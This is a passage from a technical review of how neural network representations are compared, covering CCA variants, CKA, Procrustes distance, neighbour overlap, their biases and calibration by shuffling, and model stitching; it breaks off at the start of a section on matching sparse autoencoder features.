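In the example, the cat-or-truck direction holds $100/101$ of the variance, or 99.01%. SVCCA therefore drops colour and setting, compares only the cat-or-truck directions and returns 1. With a threshold of 99.5%, it would keep colour and setting too and return 0.5. Real layers have many more directions, so moving the threshold rarely changes the score this much, but the result still depends partly on the chosen threshold.

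Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with a weighted average. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations went on changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They took the directions that were still moving to be noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the original layer it accounts for:

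$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the weighted sum $Xw_i$, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The example has weights of 10 and 1, so the score is $10/11 \approx 0.91$. The weights come from $X$ alone, and swapping the two networks can change the result.

The weighting affected at least one of their findings. They trained five networks on correctly labelled images and five on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more alike than those trained on random labels. Plain CCA showed the same broad pattern but did not detect the growing similarity in the last two layers.

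Papers compute PWCCA in different ways, so a paper that reports it needs to give the formula. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) weights each correlation by the sum of the absolute values of $h_i$ itself. If $h_i$ has length 1, that weight doesn't reflect how strong the direction was in the layer, and the example's score falls back to 0.5.

### Comparing pairs of inputs: CKA

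Kornblith and colleagues' measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares networks without matching their units or directions. For each network, it builds a table of how similar the network's representation of each input is to its representation of every other input. The linear version measures similarity with dot products, so the table for $X$ is $XX^\top$, with one row and one column per input. CKA then compares the two networks' tables.

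The dot product for the black cat and the white cat is 24.75 in both networks in the example. The dot product for the black cat and the black truck is −24.75 in the first network and −25.25 in the second. The other dot products are just as close across the two networks.

To compare the tables, multiply matching entries and add up the products. The total has a second form, $\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the size of each table gives

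$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. In the example, $Y^\top X$ has a single nonzero entry, 100, and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}$. The score is $10{,}000/10{,}001$, or 0.9999.

CKA and CCA are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the principal directions of $X$ and $Y$, written as patterns over the inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be proportional to the variance along them. Then

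$$\text{mean squared CCA} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j}\langle a_i,b_j\rangle^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle a_i,b_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Both measures add up the same overlaps, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two directions. In the example, a match between the strong directions therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a match between the weak ones would. CKA can also use other similarity functions in place of the dot product, though Kornblith and colleagues found this made little difference in most of their experiments.

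### Rotating one representation onto the other, or counting neighbours

Another approach is to move one representation as close as possible to the other and measure the gap that remains. The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows rotations and reflections:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form also works when the layers have different widths. For the photographs it gives $\sqrt{101 + 101 - 200} = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, where 0 would mean a perfect fit and each representation has a total size of about 10.

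Doubling every activation in one network would change this distance. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes an angular version that ignores overall scale. In the example, the cosine of the angle is $100/101$, so the angle is about 8 degrees. CKA puts the same pair closer to perfect agreement because it squares the singular values of $X^\top Y$ before adding them, which gives the strongest direction even more weight.

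The Procrustes distance is a metric in the mathematical sense, so if network A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. This is useful for sorting many networks into groups.

If $Q$ can only reorder units, Procrustes matches the units of the two layers one to one. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends this to layers of different widths by splitting a unit's match across several units in the other layer.

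Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores nearly all of the geometry. For each input $i$, take the $k$ inputs closest to it in each representation, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and compute the share they have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$ the photographs score 1, because each cat's nearest neighbour is the other cat and each truck's is the other truck. With $k = 2$ they score 0.5. The black cat's second neighbour is the black truck in one network and the white truck in the other, though the trucks' distances from the cat differ by only half a percent. With $k = 3$ every other photograph is a neighbour, so the score must be 1.

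*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that large models are converging on a shared representation, relies on this measure. CKA had shown only a very weak trend in early tests, according to the paper's appendix. Choosing a looser criterion is legitimate, but it limits the claim to which inputs are neighbours.

### Why the scores disagree

The table gives each measure's result for the photographs, and shows whether the result stays the same after four changes to a representation.

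| Measure | Example | Reorder units | Rotate | Rescale everything equally | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA at 99% | 1 | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Procrustes distance | 1.41 | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
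| Angular Procrustes | 8° | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 1 | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Mean correlation of matched units | 0.5 | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |

The PWCCA entries apply to the network that supplies the weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the units. That looks like a mistake, since each weight is a sum over units and so doesn't depend on their order.

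Mean CCA is 0.5 because the networks share one of their two independent signals. This is the relevant figure for whether a linear probe could read the same things from both networks. A probe on the second network couldn't recover colour at all. SVCCA is 1 because the networks' dominant signals are the same, which is the relevant comparison if the weak signals are noise. CKA is 0.9999 because the two networks arrange the photographs in almost the same way, which is what matters if later layers respond mainly to large distances.

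CCA and CKA differ in how much weight they give a weak signal, and we can't tell from the activations alone which weighting is right. If a later task depends on colour, the high CKA score hides the fact that the networks don't match on it at all. But the CCA score makes two equivalent networks look half different if colour and setting are both accidents of training.

### A theoretical reason to prefer rotations

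One way to choose among the invariances is to work out which differences retraining should produce. Earlier theory covered the last hidden layer of classifiers and language models. With perfect training on unlimited data, that layer would differ between two runs only by an invertible linear map, and CCA is invariant to such maps.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers and gives a stricter result. Suppose two runs produce the same outputs, and the layers between the representation and the output stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. Then the two representations agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, both $L$ and the error are zero.

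The bound loosens quickly, though. A distortion of 10% already allows about a quarter of the error that a distortion of 100% allows. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is difficult to test in real networks, although several common training techniques push networks towards it. The theorem is therefore a reason to try rotations first on intermediate layers, but it doesn't guarantee that rotations will be enough.

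### The layer-matching test of 2019

CKA has become the dominant measure for comparing deep networks, and a test in the 2019 paper helps explain why. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image classifiers with the same architecture but different initial weights. Leaving out the output layers, they looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another, and counted a success if both were at the same depth.

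| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing would succeed roughly 10% of the time, so most of the CCA family did about as well as guessing. Mean CCA did far worse, which means it consistently gave the wrong layers the highest scores. These were probably the layers with the most units, since convolutional layers can have more units than there are images, and CCA then gives almost any comparison a high score. The researchers also tried other thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the layers' order. CKA's normalisation was also essential, because comparing the tables of dot products without it succeeded only 22.2% of the time.

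In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, whose layers all had the same width. Every measure identified corresponding layers better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best. CCA's failure therefore seems specific to convolutional networks whose layers are very wide and differ in width, so it is a poor reason to dismiss CCA results on language models.

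The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so a measure could pass with 0.99 for the right layer and 0.98 for all the others. Passing the test is good evidence that CKA can distinguish between layers in these networks, but it doesn't show whether a CKA of 0.9 between two models is high, which depends on a null baseline.

### How much agreement each kind of alignment finds

A researcher can apply several invariances and see how the score rises as the permitted maps become more flexible. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla did this in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (NeurIPS, 2025) for four convolutional architectures on two image datasets, comparing runs that differed in their seeds. They fitted three maps from each layer to its counterpart: a reordering of the units, a rotation or reflection (Procrustes), and an unrestricted linear map. They scored each map by the correlation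 between the mapped and actual activations on held-out images.

Linear maps scored slightly higher than rotations, which scored higher than reorderings. Stretching one network's representations after rotating them onto the other's therefore added little. This is what we would expect if Nelson and colleagues' theorem roughly applies.

An unrestricted linear map has more numbers to fit than a rotation, so it can overfit more, which could cancel some of its advantage on new images. But when Kapoor and colleagues applied the same method to brain scans of four people looking at the same 1,000 photographs, they found a substantial gap between linear maps and rotations. The method can apparently detect a benefit from stretching, though imperfectly matched brain regions may have contributed to that gap.

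Reordering alone also produced sizeable correlations, which suggests that individual units have counterparts in other runs. To check this, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network, which mixes its units together, and looked for the best reordering again. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar baseline for neurons. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring layer to the highest.

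| Network and dataset | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.22–0.69 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.83 | 0.24–0.83 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

The scores almost always fell after rotation, so the original units do have some special status. But most of the correlation often remained, and only the drop is evidence of matching units. The paper reports drops of up to 202%, measured relative to the score after rotation, so the largest is a fall of about two thirds from the original score.

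The rotation made no detectable difference in image Transformers. This is unsurprising because Kapoor and colleagues compared these networks in the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no fixed meaning.

Yamins and Nayebi infer from the contravariance theorems that the choice of measure should matter little for networks that solve hard enough tasks, because networks that agree up to a linear map would also agree unit by unit. But the gaps described above show that the choice mattered a good deal for networks that classify ImageNet photographs, which is not an easy task. These networks may not meet the theorems' conditions, but in that case the theorems don't justify ignoring the choice of measure for networks like them.

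Kapoor and colleagues raise another problem for contravariance. Nearly all the Procrustes agreement appeared within the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levelled off. They conclude that shared images and architecture drive the agreement more than the final solution to the task does. This is plausible but not established, because one pass through ImageNet includes more than a million labelled examples, and they did not measure when during that pass the agreement arose. In small Pythia language models, agreement peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then held steady or fell slightly, while the models kept improving at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens.

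Agreement also depended on the inputs. With ordinary ImageNet photographs, it was strongest in the early layers and declined with depth. When Kapoor and colleagues switched to 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise, the early layers of the same networks agreed about as well as before, but the deeper layers agreed less. The decline was largest on the image sets that the networks classified worst.

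## How similarity measures mislead, and the checks that expose it

CKA can be 0.5 for two layers with nothing in common and near zero for two layers that carry the same signal. Both errors follow from the formulas, so researchers can predict when they will occur and often correct them. Most of the examples below concern CKA, but several of the problems affect other measures too.

### Wide layers and too few inputs

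CKA compares two tables of dot products, one from each network. The diagonal of each table holds every input's dot product with itself, which is always positive and usually large, so the two tables are similar along the diagonal even if the networks are unrelated.

Suppose both representations consist of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, for $n$ inputs and $d$ units. Each diagonal entry is about $d$, while the other entries scatter around zero with variance $d$. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives about $nd^2$ from the diagonal and almost nothing from the rest. The squared size of each table is about $nd^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2d$ from the rest, so

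$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.5. With 100 inputs it is 0.91, and with 100,000 it is 0.01.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for layers of different widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, which simplifies to

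$$\text{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_1}{n+d_1+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{d_2}{n+d_2+1}}.$$

One experiment compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with unrelated random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 units. The similarity score rose from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of units in the other matrices increased.

Width also inflates CKA when two representations are partly similar. If two representations of this kind would have a CKA of $c$ with unlimited inputs, the same calculation gives $(d+nc)/(d+n)$ for width $d$ and $n$ inputs. A true value of 0.25 therefore becomes about 0.63 when $n = d$. The effect is usually smaller in trained networks, because a few directions hold much of the variance and the layer behaves like a narrower one.

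The remedy is to remove the diagonal. The debiased estimator sets the diagonal entries $a_{ii}$ of each table to zero and then centres the remaining entries with

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl} \qquad (i \ne j).$$

The diagonal stays at zero, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. For unrelated data, the score is close to zero and can be slightly negative.

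Murphy and colleagues used both uncorrected and debiased CKA to compare the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at 720 images. When they shuffled the recordings so that the order no longer matched the images, uncorrected CKA barely fell. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the correctly ordered ones. Kornblith and colleagues had already described the correction in an updated version of their 2019 paper, but later papers kept using the uncorrected score.

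Other measures have different baselines for unrelated data. Gröger and colleagues found that the baseline for mean CCA is highest when a layer has about as many units as there are inputs. The baseline for neighbour overlap averages $k/(n-1)$ at any layer width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers usually don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.5. Deeper networks would look more alike because they have more pairs to compare.

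Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so there are fewer independent comparisons than layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues proved that, even without independence, the expected maximum grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The increase is therefore small for a measure whose chance scores hardly vary. But taking the maximum also favours the pair with the highest baseline, and deeper models tend to be wider.

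One solution is to choose the layers beforehand, for example by matching relative depth. Another is to pick the highest-scoring pair of layers using half of the inputs and report its score on the other half.

### A few directions that decide the score

CKA weights strong directions heavily, which can hide large losses. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured how much of a layer they could delete before CKA showed a detectable change. They took BERT's 768-unit last layer and removed its principal directions one by one, starting with the weakest. They counted a change as detectable once the reduced layer was further from the original than BERT models with different seeds are from one another. They also checked how well a linear probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews.

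| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. CKA therefore did not detect the loss of most of what the probe had been using. It detected the deletion only when about 23 of the 768 directions were left.

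A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the variance along the $i$-th direction is proportional to $1/i$. Keeping only the strongest 23 of 768 directions removes nearly half of the total variance, but the CKA between the full and the reduced layer is still

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{23} 1/i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{768} 1/i^2}} \approx 0.99.$$

The cosine in the angular Procrustes distance uses the variances without squaring them, and it falls to 0.72.

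Reporting Procrustes or CCA alongside CKA therefore helps, as does recomputing CKA after removing the few strongest directions from both networks. If the score drops sharply, the claim of similarity applies only to those directions.

### A small group of distant inputs

A few inputs can dominate CKA, just as a few directions can. Davari and colleagues, as summarised by Murphy and colleagues, showed that shifting a subset of the inputs in activation space can raise or lower CKA almost at will without changing what the network does.

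Suppose a layer's activations vary along ten uncorrelated directions, each with standard deviation 1, and that the next layer ignores an eleventh direction. Now move a random tenth of the inputs 10 units along the eleventh. The network's output stays exactly the same. But the move creates a direction with variance $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 = 9$, and the CKA between the old and the new activations is

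$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10+9^2}} \approx 0.33.$$

The same move can also make unrelated layers look similar. With enough inputs, two unrelated layers of this kind have a CKA close to zero. Moving the same tenth of the inputs by 10 units in both layers raises CKA to $81/91$, or 0.89, although the layers have nothing in common except which inputs were moved.

Ordinary training can unintentionally produce such groups of distant inputs, such as the images that cause the block structure of large classifiers. Debiasing doesn't help, because these inputs affect entries throughout the table, not just those on the diagonal. A researcher can instead list the inputs furthest from the centre and recompute the score without them.

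Neighbour overlap is also a useful check because it ignores how far away the distant inputs are. In the first example, it would stay at about 0.82 for small neighbourhoods, because the 90% of inputs that stayed in place keep about 90% of their neighbours and the 10% that moved keep about 10% of theirs.

CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree even without outliers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a test based on CKA, if one of them stretches long distances relative to short ones. Their neighbour overlap would be perfect. The low CKA would reflect a real difference in distances, but it would be misleading as evidence that the networks group inputs differently.

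### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two photographs with nearly identical pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with two scrambled networks, made by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 small photographs, the CKA was 0.99 between the first layers of the scrambled networks, but only 0.95 between those of the original network and a copy fine-tuned on photographs from the same collection.

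Their correction, deconfounded CKA, begins with a third table, $K_0$, which holds the dot products between the raw inputs. It then subtracts from each network's table $K$ the part that $K_0$ predicts:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,(K_0)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K_0)_{ij}^2}.$$

The subtraction can leave $K'$ with negative eigenvalues, which no table of dot products can have, so the method drops them and rescales the rest. It then computes CKA from the two corrected tables. The scrambled pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

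Twenty photographs are very few for a layer with thousands of activations, so the width effect may have raised the original scores too. In a larger and more convincing test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on small photographs with one trained on ImageNet, and checked whether each pair was more alike than pairs of randomised networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA detected this greater similarity in all 50 pairs. Ordinary CKA detected it in none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers randomised the weights. From the fifth block on, neither version detected it in more than 4%.

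A score of 0.99 may be right for the scrambled pair if the claim is only that the two networks arrange the photographs alike. But if the claim is that training led them to the same arrangement, pixel similarity is a competing explanation, as word counts were for the number embeddings. Correcting for pixel similarity can remove too much, because a network may have learned to preserve some of it. Running the same comparison on untrained networks is a good second control, since it doesn't assume that the inputs affect the tables linearly.

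### Noise that hides a shared signal

Similarity measures can also miss similarity that is present. Qian and Pehlevan consider a network whose activations contain only $k$ independent signals, and a second network with the same $k$ signals plus strong, unrelated noise in many other units. With $n$ inputs, CKA is at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is 0.03 for ten signals and 10,000 inputs. Even this small value is not evidence of the shared signals, because the formula for unrelated random data gives almost the same value when one layer has width $k$ and the other is extremely wide.

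A linear map from the second network to the first still fits perfectly because it can ignore the noisy units, but a map in the other direction explains only about $k/n$ of the variance. Qian and Pehlevan therefore did not use CKA as the penalty in their search for alternative solutions, since a network could have avoided the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding noise.

A similarity measure can miss signals that only one of two networks has. To check for this, researchers can fit linear maps between the networks' activations in both directions and test them on new inputs. If one map works much better than the other, one network probably contains the other's signals along with extra activity. Deleting that activity and measuring the effect on the output would show whether the network uses it.

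### Calibrating a score by shuffling the inputs

Debiased CKA corrects one measure for one problem. Gröger and colleagues proposed a procedure that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. For a maximum of 1, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the score $s$ from the two matrices of activations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that the two networks' responses to the same input no longer sit side by side, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times, with $K$ at least 200.
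3. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including the real one. At the 5% level, the threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $0.95(K+1)$, rounded up. For $K = 200$ this is the 191st of 201.
4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ if $s$ is above $\tau$, and 0 otherwise.

The share of the $K+1$ scores that are at least as high as $s$, counting $s$ itself, gives a p-value.

Shuffling destroys only the pairing between the two networks' responses and preserves each network's width, variances and outliers. The shuffled scores therefore show what the measure gives these networks when their responses are unpaired. In the earlier example with as many units as inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 came out as 0.625. Shuffled scores would cluster around 0.5, and using 0.5 as the threshold gives $(0.625-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.25$. The actual threshold differs slightly from the average shuffled score, so the correction would recover about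 0.25. In simulations with known signals, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased version.

If the reported figure is the maximum score over all pairs of layers, the threshold must also be computed from maximum scores. Each round applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputes the scores for all pairs and keeps only the maximum. The $K$ maxima then replace the shuffled scores in step 3. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, which affects how high the maximum can rise by chance.

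Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work. With 144 pairs of unrelated layers, about seven would pass a 5% threshold by chance, and the maximum would be one of them. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that this method still inflated the scores of deep networks, while calibrating the maximum itself did not.

The procedure takes little compute for CKA, because shuffling only relabels the rows and columns of an existing table. It took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a graphics card from 2017. The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video, for example, are not, and shuffling them individually can make the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such groups, for instance by moving whole videos.

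The larger limitation is the null hypothesis that the two networks have no relationship at all. Rejecting it is much weaker than showing that they have the same representation. Gröger and colleagues rejected it at the 5% level for all 204 pairs of image and language models they tested, and most pairs had the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. Two networks that share only a response to the brightness of a picture could give the same result.

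For this reason, calibration leaves several of the other problems unsolved. If the same distant inputs dominate both networks, shuffling stops pairing them with each other, so the real score is still higher than the shuffled scores. Shuffling also breaks the link to the raw inputs, so similarity inherited from the inputs counts as real. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise. Photographs have much more structure, so the scrambled networks of Cui and colleagues might well have counted as similar even after calibration.

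A calibrated score needs an upper reference as well as a zero. A natural choice is the score between two runs that differ only in their random seed, since it shows how much agreement to expect when the rest of the setup is the same.

### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can find out which measures to trust by applying them to networks whose differences they already know. Ding and colleagues wanted measures to have sensitivity, which means responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity, which means not responding to changes that don't. The deletion experiment tested sensitivity. To test specificity, they compared pairs of BERT models trained with different seeds. PWCCA placed the seventh layer of one model further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA distinguished the other model's seventh layer from layers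 4 and 10 of the same network, and Procrustes did so for layers at least four or five apart.

PWCCA does badly here only if we assume that runs with different seeds have nearly the same representation, which is often what a researcher is using the measure to find out. Ding and colleagues recognised this and built a second test that doesn't depend on the assumption. They collected many representations, took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference, and checked whether representations further from it, by the measure being tested, also differed more from it in accuracy. The table shows the rank correlations for language models, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

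| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and seed | Film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and seed | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
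| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the best measure or close to it in every row, but its average was only slightly higher (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA). The fourth row, which covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT fine-tuned with different seeds, is more informative about seeds. The copies performed similarly on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences, even though they were computed only from activations on familiar sentences. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds therefore reflected real differences in behavior.

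No measure was very useful in the last two rows. A high similarity score between two such models is only weak evidence that they will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

Another test checks whether a similarity measure can pick out a known network's architecture from several candidates. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, treated one image network as if it were an unknown brain and compared it with six candidates of different architectures. One candidate had the same architecture as the target, in most cases with a different seed. CKA always ranked it first, although some wrong candidates came close. Linear regression, a common method in neuroscience, ranked a wrong architecture first for several layers. For some layers of a ResNet, which has no recurrent connections, it ranked a recurrent network first.

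The task became harder when the exact architecture was not among the candidates. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 Transformers with convolutional and Transformer targets, to see whether networks of the same kind as the target scored higher. CKA showed no significant difference between the two kinds for 7 of the 18 layers in one convolutional target and 7 of the 24 in one Transformer target. The two kinds of network may represent images alike in those layers, or CKA may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

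Han and colleagues also found that identification was harder with pictures of textures and noise than with natural photographs. The number of pictures may explain part of this result. The texture set had only 135 pictures, while the others had at least 3,000, and the study used uncorrected CKA on samples of 3,000 units. With 135 pictures and 3,000 units, the width effect alone would give unrelated random data a score of about 0.96, so a correct answer could score only slightly higher.

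*ReSi* (2024) extends this approach to a standard benchmark that applies six tests to 24 measures on language, image and graph models. It is meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular kind of data or architecture, but it doesn't cover comparisons between image and language models. It therefore doesn't show which measure to use when testing claims that the two are converging.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

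Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. According to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), the idea goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. A researcher takes the first $i$ layers of network $f$ and the layers of network $g$ after its $j$-th, freezes both, and trains a small layer $T$ between them. In the notation of *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), the combined network is

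$$x \;\mapsto\; g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

The usual method trains $T$ on the original task. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as $g$, $f$'s representation contains what the rest of $g$ needs, in a form $T$ can translate. Accuracy is also easier to interpret than a CKA score such as 0.8.

However, $T$ can succeed without translating $f$'s representation into $g$'s. Suppose $f$'s late layers separate cats from trucks. A flexible $T$ could then give $g$ one fixed pattern for every cat and another for every truck, using any patterns that $g$ classifies correctly. The combined network would be accurate even if $g$ normally represents each photograph's colours, edges and background at that point.

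Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found behaviour that fits this account. In small ResNets, they could connect a late layer of one network to a much earlier point in another and still get high accuracy, though one would expect layers so far apart to represent images quite differently. They suspected that the stitch produced representations unlike those the receiving network normally uses, but that still led to similar results.

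One way to check is to train $T$ to reproduce $g$'s own activations, $g_{\le j}(x)$, instead of the correct answers, and then measure accuracy. Restricting $T$ to a rotation also limits the new patterns it can create. Stitching from an untrained network provides a null baseline, which shows how much of the accuracy $T$ and the receiving layers can achieve without learned features from $f$.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) uses a harder test. It generates new images that the first network represents in nearly the same way as the real ones, and runs both stitching and CKA on them. If the second network doesn't treat the new images like the originals, the two networks ignore different changes to an image, which ordinary test images may never reveal. Stitching and CKA could give quite different results on the generated images.

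*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* uses kernel alignment, the quantity underlying CKA, to bound the error after stitching, so under its assumptions closely aligned representations should stitch well. The bound doesn't imply that representations that stitch well are closely aligned, and the distant layers that Hernandez and colleagues connected suggest that they often aren't.

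## Matching features between separately trained sparse dictionaries

To find which features two networks share, researchers often look first for directions in activation space that each respond to one recognisable thing, then try to match those directions between the networks. They do this because a similarity score for a whole layer doesn't identify the shared features, and comparing single neurons doesn't help much, since few neurons have a close counterpart in every network trained from a different seed. They usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one.

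### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE approximates each activation vector by a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it has two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{F} z_j\,d_j.$$

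Here $h$ holds the larger network's $d$ activations at one token. The encoder turns them into $F$ numbers $z_j$, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each $z_j$ by its direction $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with length 1, and adds up the results. A dictionary feature is a direction $d_j$ together with the inputs on which $z_j$ is above zero. Training adjusts both steps to reduce

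$$\mathcal L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(z),$$

where the second term penalises activity. In the older ReLU version, $\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$ is the sum of the $z_j$, known as an L1 penalty. The TopK version needs no penalty because $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A typical SAE for GPT-2 has $d = 768$, $F = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, so it describes every activation vector with at most 64 of its 16,384 directions.

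Explained variance is the usual measure of reconstruction quality. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one only as good as always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

### Matching by direction or by activation

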